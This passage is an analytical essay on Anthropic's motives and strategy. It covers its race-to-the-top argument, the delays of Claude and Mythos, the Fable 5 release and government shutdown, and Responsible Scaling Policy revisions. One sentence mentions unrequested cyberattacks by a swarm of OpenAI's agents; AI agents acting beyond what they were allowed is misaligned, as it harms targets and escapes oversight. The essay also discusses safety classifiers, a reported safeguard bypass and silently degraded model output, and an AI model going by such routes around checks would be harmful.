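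The order is what one would expect if OpenAI and Google DeepMind had imitated Anthropic. Their designs are also similar to Anthropic's, with defined levels of dangerous capability and safeguards matched to each. Anthropic had the idea before Britain asked for such policies. In March 2023, it wrote that it planned to commit publicly to developing models beyond a certain capability only if they could meet safety standards. Britain announced its summit in June.

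The timing fits outside pressure better than Anthropic's example, since Meta and xAI published in the month of the Seoul deadline. An outside research group, ARC Evals (now METR), had also developed the idea and was promoting it to AI companies, so the policies may be similar partly because they drew on that group's work. Both explanations are probably right, in that governments got the companies to publish something and Anthropic gave them a model to follow. Without Anthropic, most of them would still have produced a policy, but perhaps a later and vaguer one.

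Ellen thinks the example did harm, because Anthropic promoted minimal voluntary policies to British and American officials and so helped delay binding rules. Copying a policy is also much easier than following one. But even CA23 (2026), a hostile pseudonymous writer, grants in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a long critique on LessWrong, that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

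Anthropic's influence is just as hard to isolate in a newer case. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to admitting embedded evaluators, and Amodei noted in November that a White House accord had since recommended similar steps across the industry. Anthropic moved first, but everyone was also reacting to that summer's cyberattacks by a swarm of OpenAI's agents, which nobody had asked for.

There is also a dispute over how far ahead Anthropic needs to be for any of this to work. In October 2026, Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, published a list of complaints about the company. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes the list, which includes Anthropic's comment that "you can't do safety from second place." Amodei agreed that the company could have handled that episode better. He maintained that the race to the top is "hugely more effective" when a company at the frontier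 practices it, but in a footnote to the November essay he wrote that it still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. If so, Anthropic could give up some of its lead and keep part of the benefit.

### A break-even calculation

Amodei acknowledged in the November essay that being ahead "also accelerates the field." Anthropic therefore makes the world safer only if the safety benefits of its being ahead outweigh the risk added by that acceleration, and nobody can measure either.

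Suppose the risk of an AI catastrophe is 20 percent without Anthropic. Suppose also that, with Anthropic, there is a 25 percent chance that it leads the industry and cuts the risk to 12 percent, and that otherwise the risk stays at 20 percent. The overall risk is then 0.25 × 12 + 0.75 × 20 = 18 percent, so founding Anthropic lowers it by 2 percentage points.

Now suppose that adding another well-funded competitor makes the whole industry move faster and leaves less time for safety work. If the speed-up adds 2 points to the overall risk, it cancels the gain. If it adds 3, the risk is 21 percent and the world would have been safer without Anthropic, even though Anthropic is by far the safest company to have in the lead. A race to the top would raise the break-even point. If rivals copied enough good practices to lower the risk by 1 point in the futures that Anthropic does not lead, the speed-up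 would have to add more than 2.75 points to outweigh the gain.

Amodei's view of how much extra time is worth suggests that even a short speed-up could reach that level. He wrote in September that "even an extra year or two" for alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. If two extra years would cut it from 20 percent to 10, at a steady 5 points a year, losing just under five months would add 2 points. But Amodei also thinks that extra time was worth little while models were too weak to learn much from, so haste in 2022 did less harm than the same haste would do now. This strengthens the case for founding Anthropic but weakens the case for its present pace.

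The assumed benefit of 8 points in futures where Anthropic leads is also open to doubt. CA23 describes the company's apparent strategy as racing to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then using its lead for alignment research. It predicts that this lead will be less than a month. At 5 points a year, a month is worth about 0.4 points. Anthropic would have to get most of the 8 points in other ways, such as training its models more carefully than a rival would.

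How much it helps to have a careful developer in the lead depends on how hard alignment is. Anthropic described three possibilities in 2023. If alignment is easy, a catastrophe is unlikely whoever leads. If it is hard but solvable, a careful leader could make a large difference. If nobody can solve it, Anthropic's job is to gather the evidence and "sound the alarm," which would mean announcing that its own main product must not advance. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

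Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic is great if the problems are difficult but within reach of its methods, and that things look grim for everyone if they are beyond those methods. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complained that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. The criticism is fair. Amodei's claim that the right choices can make the risks "very small" is a claim about how hard alignment is, and much of the case for Anthropic depends on it.

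### How financial interest can bias the estimates

Small errors are enough to reverse the result. Suppose Anthropic actually has a one-in-four chance of leading and would cut the risk by 8 points if it did, but speeds up the field enough to add 2.5 points. Its existence then raises the overall risk by half a point. A founder who estimates a one-in-three chance of leading, a cut of 10 points and an added risk of 1.5 points from the speed-up will calculate a net benefit of about 1.8 points. None of those guesses is absurd, and no available evidence would clearly refute any of them.

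A financial interest can bias all three guesses in the same direction through motivated reasoning. People examine an unwelcome argument harder than a welcome one. A founder who hears that Anthropic accelerates the field will look for flaws in that claim, and may well find real ones, but has less reason to look as hard for flaws in the claim that a careful leader makes a big difference. Recruitment adds to the effect because people who find the whole argument unconvincing mostly don't apply. Nobody can discover the error by experience, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the founders had stayed at OpenAI.

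The bias can arise without greed. Zarkesh thinks that Anthropic's staff are altruistic and that this is part of the problem. If they believe their company is more likely than its competitors to do good, they have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which makes compromises on safety easier to justify.

In 2023 Anthropic acknowledged that it might be wrong to expect rapid AI progress, writing that "perhaps we're biased by our work on AI development." It did not raise the same doubt about its belief that the world needed Anthropic, though a financial interest would matter more there. Its critics also have reputations to protect, but much less money depends on whether they are right.

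### Whether stopping alone would help

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligent AI, discusses the morality of this choice in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (writing as So8res, 2026). He does not claim to know whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone because one expects to do it more safely than the competition. But he is confident that anyone who does so has an even greater duty to do everything possible to "change the circumstances."

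Anthropic's own reasoning implies that people who build dangerous technology only because others won't stop should want everyone to stop, and should tell the public plainly why. Soares thinks Amodei falls short of this standard. He says that when the journalist Anderson Cooper asked Amodei in September 2026 whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans, Amodei changed the subject, and came closest to answering when he said that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high."

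Amodei's calls that autumn for the whole industry to slow down partly meet the duty. But in November he still described stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable." He said that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the technology would bring great benefits, and that developers could make it safe. He is therefore not quite the reluctant builder Soares has in mind. Someone who thinks a pause is undesirable is building AI partly because they want it, and would have a reason to continue even if every rival offered to stop.

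In *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, rejects both halves of Amodei's claim. Lifland wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, while negotiators seek an international slowdown. Development would resume, slowly, only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race.

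Anthropic could also stop without waiting for any agreement. Its defenders reply that this might achieve little, because competitors would take its customers and hire much of its staff, and frontier AI development would continue with fewer cautious people working on it.

Some critics think this argument underrates how shocking a shutdown would be. If a company this large shut down its main business because the product might cause human extinction, politicians and the employees of other labs would have to take the danger more seriously. One participant in the debate guessed that the world would gain five to ten years if Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all stopped, and therefore considered getting any one of them to stop real progress.

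Others reject judging the decision by its consequences. They argue that nobody may murder a man just because other people plan to murder him and are more likely to succeed. Defenders of Anthropic reply that refusing to commit murder leaves the victim alive, while a lab that refuses to build AI leaves humanity exposed to the labs that continue. But the man in the example is also exposed to other murderers. The reply succeeds only if good enough consequences can excuse taking part, which these critics deny.

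If Anthropic's lead is as short as CA23 says, stopping alone would probably delay the frontier by months at most. The larger effect would be political, and nobody can predict that with much confidence. Anthropic could also choose something between stopping and leading, such as staying slightly behind the best public models, as it did with the first Claude. It would keep most of the research benefit and accelerate the field less, but it would lose some revenue and some of the influence that Amodei says comes from being at the front.

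### Why commercial success is weak evidence of motive

A founder who believes all five premises and a founder who only wants to be rich will both raise money, buy chips and release powerful models. Calvin's list included $500 billion in deals for computing power, a team designing Anthropic's own chips and heavy spending on speeding up its AI research. Amodei replied that a good fraction of what Calvin criticized followed from the company's "basic theory of change," and Mowshowitz reports that he considered these items ordinary business.

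Amodei is right that his theory predicts such conduct, but so does the theory that Anthropic is an ordinary company. If a sincere Anthropic would have signed the computing deals with probability 0.9 and an insincere one with probability 0.95, an observer who started at even odds should, after learning of the deals, put the probability that Anthropic is sincere at about 49 percent. The deals are therefore poor evidence of insincerity, and Anthropic's commercial success is no better as evidence of sincerity.

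Amodei replied to Calvin by citing decisions that had cost Anthropic money, and such decisions are more informative. Constantin (2026) reported in *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top* that Amodei said the company had held back its Mythos model for four months and turned away firms under Chinese control.

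## Decisions to delay, restrict or release models

A company that holds back a finished AI model loses the revenue it could have earned by selling access. Anthropic held back the first Claude in 2022 and a model called Mythos in 2026. It released a version of Mythos with safeguards two months after warning the public about the model. It also weakened some users' results for a short time without telling them.

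### The first Claude

In the summer of 2022, Anthropic had about 50 employees and a working chatbot. *Anthropic*, Singh's profile for Open Magazine, reports that some employees wanted to delay its release because they feared a successful Claude would prompt other labs to rush out their own chatbots with less testing. *Inside Anthropic*, Perrigo's profile for Time, reports that Dario Amodei shared this worry and held Claude back while safety testing continued. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, and Anthropic introduced Claude in March 2023.

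Amodei told Perrigo in 2024 that he suspected the decision was right, though it was "not totally clear-cut." Perrigo's own estimate was that it had probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. In a podcast interview in February 2026, Amodei said that "probably the world gained a few months" and that the decision had clearly hurt the business, according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*. NDTV, covering the same interview, reported that Anthropic had lost its lead in the market as a result.

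The estimate of billions depends on hindsight. Amodei gave up a chance to get ahead, which was worth something, but he did not knowingly turn down billions. In the summer of 2022 nobody knew how popular a chatbot would be, and OpenAI itself presented ChatGPT as a research preview. Anthropic was also under little immediate pressure to earn money, because it had raised $580 million that April in a round led by Sam Bankman-Fried of FTX.

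Fear of starting a race also explains only part of the delay. By Amodei's account, Anthropic was free to release Claude once ChatGPT was out, yet it took another three and a half months to do so. A few partners, including Notion, Quora and DuckDuckGo, tested the model for months before its release. The product may have needed more work, or the company may have lacked the computing power to serve the public. The evidence for a shortage is circumstantial, but a startup of 50 people would have struggled to serve millions of users. If Claude needed three and a half months of preparation regardless of when it launched, a mid-August decision to release it would have put it on the market at about the same time as ChatGPT. Fear of a race would then account for about half of the seven months between August and March.

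The decision is still good evidence that the founders meant what they said. Hardly anyone outside the industry had heard of Claude, so holding it back earned Anthropic no public credit at the time. Many people in AI safety later took the delay as a sign that the company put safety before money, but Amodei could not have counted on that in 2022.

It is less clear whether the delay did any good. Amodei compared his choice to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, although both would be better off if neither did. Anthropic held back without any agreement that OpenAI would do the same. Claude may also have influenced the race even though Anthropic kept it private. One participant in an online debate estimated a 30 percent chance that OpenAI built ChatGPT partly because someone had seen or heard about a demonstration of Claude.

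Amodei later argued that early models taught researchers little and that being in front brings influence, and both points are also arguments against the delay. The episode is therefore better evidence that the founders were sincere than that their plan was sound. By March 2024 Anthropic was selling Claude 3, by some measures the most capable public model of its time, despite a reported assurance that it would not advance the frontier.

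### Mythos, Fable and the charge that fear is marketing

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it called "strikingly capable" of finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. It published a 244-page report on the model but announced no plans to sell it, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. Instead, it started Project Glasswing, which gave the model to organizations responsible for important software so that they could fix vulnerabilities before attackers had similar tools. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reported that the program began with 12 American technology and financial companies, including Amazon and Microsoft, and soon added about 40 more.

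Some people saw the warning as advertising. InfoQ (2026) reported that commenters on Reddit recalled GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in 2019 and at first withheld over safety concerns. One skeptic thought Mythos might really be good at finding vulnerabilities, but suspected that Anthropic was also withholding it because it was extremely expensive to run or disappointing at other work. Ben Thompson wrote in Stratechery that he sympathized with cynics who see the company's warnings as scare-mongering for marketing.

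The best independent evidence comes from *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, by the AI Security Institute, a British government body. The institute gave the model exercises in which it had to break into a system and retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also tested models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from first scouting to full control, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

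These results rule out the idea that Anthropic invented the danger, though they do not show that Mythos could break into a well-defended bank. The simulated network had no defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. Mythos also failed to finish a second simulation that involved industrial equipment.

In later tests described in the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched the first version of Mythos Preview by finishing the 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version of Mythos Preview finished it in 6 of 10 and became the first model to complete the second simulation. Anthropic had a real lead, but only of months, and the length of the tasks that models could handle was doubling every few months.

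Anthropic's warnings about Mythos can be true and still help to sell it. Security teams want a model that finds flaws nobody else can find, and the publicity gave them reason to want Mythos before most could have it. But Anthropic refused to sell it to most customers for nine weeks. (Amodei's figure of four months presumably includes time before the announcement.) The company could hope to earn back much of the lost revenue later, which makes the delay what CSET calls a reducible cost and a weaker signal than a permanent sacrifice.

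The cost would also have been smaller if Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve everyone. Its terms for Fable, the public version, are consistent with such a shortage. For the first week, subscribers could use at most half of their weekly allowance on it, and after that they had to buy extra credits. But a shortage would better explain a high price or a small launch than Anthropic's choice of early users, who ran software that many other people depend on.

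Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, calling it "a Mythos-class model that we've made safe for general use" in its launch post. A less guarded version, Mythos 5, went only to trusted partners. Axios noted in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) that less than three months before the public release, the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient.

Anthropic explained that it had built better safeguards. Small AI systems called classifiers monitored each conversation, and when they detected a request about hacking or dangerous biology, they passed it to the weaker Opus 4.8 and notified the user. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests too, so that a dangerous one would have to look very innocent to get through. The company said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had moved staff from other teams in the month before launch to double the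 number of people working on the problem. It also began keeping customers' data for 30 days to help detect misuse.

Nathan Lambert, who builds openly available models and criticized other parts of the release, wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that the visible limits on cybersecurity and biology were frustrating but intellectually consistent. These limits also made the product worse for paying customers, and an indifferent company would have wanted to keep them as narrow as it safely could.

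The timing of Fable's release is more suspicious. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that Fable came out just over a week after Anthropic confidentially filed for its public offering. If the delay was meant to give defenders time, they could have used more, because they had not finished their repairs. *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) said on May 22 that the company and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities, and that the bottleneck was now verifying, disclosing and patching them.

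Anthropic could reply that its safeguards kept Fable's users from accessing the dangerous abilities, and that waiting longer would have achieved less once GPT-5.5 was publicly available. A company losing ground to a competitor would also make the second argument. The April decision to withhold Mythos supports the readings in which Anthropic's purpose is sincere. The June release is consistent with those readings, but equally consistent with the displacement reading, since a sincere company under heavy competitive pressure would also have looked for the earliest release date it could defend.

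### Hidden limits on building rival models

Within hours of Fable's release, readers found a fourth restriction in its 319-page system card. When users asked for help with frontier AI development, such as building the systems that train large models, Fable would give weaker help without telling them. Anthropic could do this by altering the user's request, adjusting the model's internal activity while it answered, or switching in a small amount of extra training. It estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, from fewer than 0.1 percent of organizations.

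Anthropic's stated reason was that recent models could now speed up their own development. It said it was worried about "accelerating other AI developers" whose safeguards might not match the danger of what they built. Its terms of service already barred customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but Anthropic argued that a technical limit would also stop companies willing to break those terms.

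The launch post did not mention this restriction. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), an essay by someone with friends at the company, called the omission misleading because the post listed the other three kinds of restriction and promised that users would know whenever one applied. The author and many friends in safety research could not tell whether their work would trigger the hidden limits, so they hesitated to use Fable at all. Goldman reported that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, told followers the policy greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety was hype to justify monopolistic behavior.

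Anthropic backed down almost immediately and apologized, and from that week Fable visibly passed such requests to Opus 4.8. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation. Anthropic said a visible safeguard takes time to make robust because people can probe it until they find a way around it. An invisible safeguard could be narrower and ready sooner, with few false alarms. The company said it had chosen invisibility to release Fable "quickly and safely," and that this was the wrong tradeoff.

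The restriction stayed, and outsiders can't easily tell whether the motive was safety or competition. If Anthropic is the most careful developer, as it believes, slowing everyone else makes the world safer and also protects its market. Anthropic would have introduced the limits when its models first became useful enough at AI research to benefit a rival, whichever motive it had.

The two motives would sometimes lead to different rules, though. A company worried about careless labs would try to exempt safety researchers and competitors with strong safeguards, which a company worried about market share would have no reason to do. Anthropic's filter screened requests by subject, so it treated careful and careless developers alike. That looks more like a competitive motive, but sorting millions of users by how careful they are would be very difficult, and Anthropic could not even reliably check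 which country they came from.

Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast.ai, argued in comments quoted by Fortune (2026) that to slow down recursive self-improvement, the lab with the best model should agree not to use it for frontier AI work and should let everyone else use it. Anthropic did the opposite. Howard's proposal would not stop progress, because other labs could use the model to advance the frontier themselves. But he identified a real asymmetry, since a company that thinks AI research by AI is dangerous, and restricts it only for others, is relying entirely on the belief that it can handle the danger better than they can.

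The secrecy is better evidence of Anthropic's motive than the restriction itself. If hidden limits were harder to defeat, Anthropic had more reason to use them against cyberattacks and biological weapons, but it chose visible limits there. Anthropic's own explanation was that hiding the limits mainly let it launch sooner, so it put the launch date ahead of its users' right to know what they were getting. It did describe the policy in its system card, which a company planning real sabotage would be unlikely to do.

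Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* says the motive may have been a mixture of safety and competition, accepts either as a legitimate reason not to help rivals, and calls hiding the limits a serious mistake that Anthropic fixed within 48 hours. Thompson went further. He thought the policy showed that Anthropic did not want anyone else to build frontier models, and he noted that the company had shown it was willing to alter a model silently to get its way. The Defense Department had called Anthropic a supply-chain risk a few months earlier, and officials who feared that the company might someday degrade a product they relied on could now cite an example.

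The episode is weak evidence of sincerity, because restricting 0.03 percent of traffic requires little sacrifice and hampers competitors. It is also weak evidence that the safety reason was a pretext, and it best fits motivated reasoning.

### The order that took Fable offline

Three days after the launch, the US government forced Fable and Mythos 5 off the market. Researchers at Amazon, which had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, had found a way to bypass some of Fable's safeguards and had reported it to Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the bypass on a call with White House officials about another matter. The officials sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading labs' models.

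The administration and Anthropic disagree about what happened on Friday, June 12. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quoted an official as saying the administration had spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company said the government called at 1 p.m., gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, and did not explain the threat. Fortune (2026) reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said officials had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that Amodei refused.

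That afternoon Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed export controls, which are normally used to keep sensitive technology from foreign rivals. Anthropic now needed a license to give either model to any foreign national, including people living in the United States and its own foreign employees. It could not check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut the models down for everyone.

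Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the bypass was narrow and had revealed only minor vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. The company said that no tester had found a method that unlocked the model's dangerous abilities in general. It added that if regulators applied the same standard to everyone, they would in effect halt all new releases by frontier companies.

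Thompson asked why a company that says it wants government oversight would fight a government that was providing some. Anthropic answered that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts." That position is consistent, and the directive did not meet those conditions, since the government published neither the order nor its reasons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* called the order's breadth unprecedented and noted speculation that the administration was singling Anthropic out after their earlier dispute. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal group LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground."

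Most of the technical evidence favors Anthropic, though the company supplied or relayed much of it. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic gave the Amazon report, told Axios that the response seemed far out of proportion to the report's contents. The researchers had asked questions that ordinary defenders would ask. Anthropic later found that every model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the report's only attack demonstration. It also said that government testers had examined the original safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

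Officials had other reasons for distrust. The administration had approved a list of 111 organizations to receive Mythos. Anthropic then told it that about 50 more had been added, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. The National Security Agency was pressing for emergency controls before Fable came out, according to a Washington Post report cited by Herrera and Nolan. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been "overly confident," and that a fix or a pause would have avoided the dispute.

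Anthropic's refusal to pause Fable is poor evidence of its motives. A company that put safety above everything might have paused it for a day or two while it checked, but Anthropic already had the Amazon report and thought the bypass harmless. It would have lost customers by pausing without, in its own assessment, making anyone safer. A company indifferent to safety would also have refused, to protect its revenue. The shutdown that followed is no evidence of motive at all, because the law required it.

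The order bears on the charge that Anthropic's warnings are marketing, because it shows that frightening people about one's own product is a riskier sales strategy than critics assume. Anthropic had spent two months warning publicly about how dangerous models like Mythos were, and the government acted on the warning by taking away the company's best product. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. Anthropic probably did not foresee this, so the loss is not evidence that its warnings were sincere.

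The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies on June 26. Four days later Lutnick withdrew the license requirement, ending what Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) called an 18-day standoff. Fable returned on July 1. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that stopped the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. It also promised the government earlier access to powerful models, staff to help test them, and computing power for research. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a common scale for judging how serious a bypass is.

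If Anthropic was sincere, it would have wanted some of these promises anyway, since it had worked with government testers for nearly two years. It also had strong commercial reasons to settle. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, noted that open hostility with the administration, or the risk of officials switching off its models again, could have obstructed the public offering.

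The new classifier was more clearly a concession. Anthropic described the behavior the classifier blocked as routine defensive work, so by its own account the blocking added little safety and mainly helped get the product back. In a later version, Fable 5.1, Anthropic again allowed users to search for some kinds of vulnerabilities.

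## Safety promises and their revision

A commitment is a promise that binds its maker when keeping it becomes disadvantageous. The form of a company's promise partly determines what holds the company to it then.

| Form of promise | Example from Anthropic | What deters the company from breaking it |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken assurance | Early investors recall hearing that it would not push the frontier | The goodwill of the people who heard it |
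| Written policy that the company can amend | The Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) | Embarrassment, since anyone can compare versions |
| Promise conditional on rivals | A pledge to delay a dangerous model while Anthropic has a clear lead | Embarrassment, if outsiders can tell that the condition holds |
| Legal duty | California's rule that frontier developers publish a safety framework | Penalties that the company cannot waive |

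### The assurance about the frontier

Several people who dealt with Anthropic in its early years thought it had promised not to push the frontier of AI capability. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, believed this was an explicit policy. The pseudonymous writer Gwern talked with Dario Amodei in late October 2022 and came away thinking that Anthropic would train models at or beyond the frontier for safety research, but would release only second-best models and wait for someone else to move first. A critic of the company later reported that Nishad Singh, a former FTX executive, had the same impression.

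None of them has produced a document. Early on, one of Anthropic's leaders said publicly that the company "shouldn't be racing ahead" or building models far bigger than other organizations' models, but needed some "reasonably close to state of the art." That statement rules out a large lead over other organizations but allows a small one.

If the assurance was ever a policy, Anthropic has abandoned it. Claude 1 and Claude 2 fit Gwern's account, since OpenAI's GPT-4 was better than both. Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024, did not fit, and Anthropic presented it as an advance on the frontier. In November 2026 Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently, ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first overall and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second.

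Some employees have answered that it described the company's priorities at the time and was never a commitment. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that looks for flaws in its alignment work, wrote in March 2024 that the company had once relied on thinking carefully about when to release models, but would now write safety commitments into the RSP and "scale and deploy only within the confines of the RSP." Amodei has since defended being ahead, while writing that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission.

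Amodei may have meant a plan that his listeners took as a promise. Gwern wrote down his recollection only after learning of Moskovitz's, so the two accounts are not fully independent. But an ordinary investor would not have been pleased to hear that a company planned to sell second-best products. The assurance appealed to people who feared an AI race, and Anthropic was raising money from such people.

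Amodei probably meant what he said in 2022, because Anthropic was holding back the first Claude at the time. He then seems to have changed his mind without telling the people who had relied on him. If he thought of the assurance as a plan, he could have announced the change in March 2024 with little downside. His silence is a reason to give less weight to later spoken assurances, even if he was sincere when he gave this one.

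### How the 2023 policy worked

On Hubinger's account, the RSP took over from informal restraint, which made it matter more whether the policy would bind. The first version worked in four steps:

1. Anthropic named capabilities that would make a model dangerous, such as the ability to help people make biological weapons.
2. It matched each level of danger with a set of safeguards called an *AI Safety Level*, or ASL. ASL-3, for example, required stronger protection against misuse and against theft of the model's *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model.
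3. It tested models as they grew, to learn whether they were approaching the next level.
4. If a model was about to reach a level whose safeguards were not ready, Anthropic had to pause.

The testing schedule included a margin for error. Anthropic was to repeat its tests whenever a model's *effective compute*, a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms, had grown fourfold, and to set its warning line at one-sixth of the dangerous level. A model just under the line at one test would therefore be tested again before it could reach the dangerous level.

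*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, describes the last step as a commitment to pause development and deployment if Anthropic could not put adequate protections in place in time. In the original wording, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's safety procedures fall behind. Anthropic also promised to "manage our plans and finances to support a pause in model training."

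In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky (2026) explains that METR, which he worked with on the idea in 2023, suggested an exception for a careful company whose rivals were racing ahead. Such a company could continue scaling if it had exhausted every other way to prevent the danger, but it should tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own scaling was "no longer safe." Anthropic likewise warned in its policy that it might revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones.

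The RSP changed what Anthropic did. In May 2025 the company activated ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer show that its newest model posed little risk of helping people make weapons. Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time that January to work on the policy, writes that researchers had prioritized the company's classifiers largely because of the RSP. Installing them required work from many departments that had other priorities, and false alarms annoyed customers. Anthropic accepted these drawbacks without proof that the danger was real, which is fair evidence that the policy was more than branding.

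### Revisions before and after February 2026

Anthropic keeps the versions of the policy online, with notes on most changes. These are the main ones:

| Version | What became looser | What became stricter |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Routine tests every six months instead of three; no promise to prepare financially for a pause; no promise to define the next level's tests in advance | A new threshold for AI that speeds up AI research; more criticism of risk assessments from inside and outside the company |
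| 2.1, March 2025 | | A new threshold for models that could help state weapons programs |
| 2.2, May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No commitment to pause regardless of what rivals do | Regular public reports on risk; published safety goals with dates |
| 3.2, April 2026 | | Trustees may request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers |
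| 3.4, July 2026 | Complete risk reports go to at least 200 employees instead of all cleared staff | Anthropic must disclose when it redacts a public report |

When Anthropic issued version 2.0 of its policy, it admitted several small breaches of the original. For example, it had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged that these breaches had created little risk. Its willingness to disclose such minor lapses suggests that it cared about more than its image.

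But the changelog did not mention that the same revision dropped two promises, one to plan for a pause and one to define the tests for ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model. Anthropic acknowledged dropping the second five months later, in the notes to version 2.1, but presented it as a new decision. Preparing for a pause would have cost substantial money at a company that was raising and spending billions, so investors and employees had good reason to want to know that the first promise was gone.

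Anthropic made the May 2025 change about a week before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to require ASL-3 safeguards. The earlier text had exempted the company from protecting its model weights against insiders only if they worked for highly sophisticated states. The new text extended the exemption to all sophisticated insiders, including Anthropic's own skilled employees. The company argued that the danger at this level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to result from a trick that defeats the safeguards than from an employee stealing the weights.

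That argument is reasonable, but nothing in it was new in May 2025. Karnofsky writes that staff had disagreed about what the standard required, and that stopping technical employees with authorized access was unrealistic in the time available. Anthropic seems to have settled the question when it had a launch to make, and in a way that let it go ahead.

### The end of the unilateral pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* took effect on February 24, 2026. It divides the old policy into what Anthropic plans to do itself and what it recommends for the whole industry. Under the recommendations, a developer of dangerous models should "make a strong argument" that those models will not cause a catastrophe. Anthropic wrote that it hoped to advance these recommendations but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

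Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. Both concern "highly capable" models, which the February text defined as models able to compress two years of AI progress into one. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model," it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument for safety or loses its lead. If all the competitors with such models can make strong arguments for safety, Anthropic will at least match their precautions, and will delay until it does.

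These promises do not cover the situation Anthropic's leaders most often describe, a close race with at least one careless rival. One such rival cancels the obligation. If Anthropic had five close competitors and each independently had an 80 percent chance of being demonstrably careful, the chance that all five were would be only about 33 percent. The promise about a clear lead will not help much either if CA23 is right that Anthropic's lead will be less than a month. Karnofsky himself thinks the upsides and downsides of these promises are "pretty low," partly because companies know little about one another's unreleased models.

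The threshold has also been hard to define. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), still the current version in December, covers models that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, as well as a doubling in the pace of AI progress that automation plausibly helped to cause. In the company's example, effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, so doubling the pace would mean two years' progress in one, or 81-fold growth. The threshold would not be met if AI tools greatly sped up research but other factors left the overall pace of progress unchanged.

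After readers questioned version 3.0, Anthropic clarified in April that it remained free to pause in other circumstances. In the July text, Anthropic adds that it "would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" to make its models safer. Outsiders can learn something about the company's intentions from this statement, but they could never use it to show that Anthropic had broken its word.

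### Safety goals and risk reports

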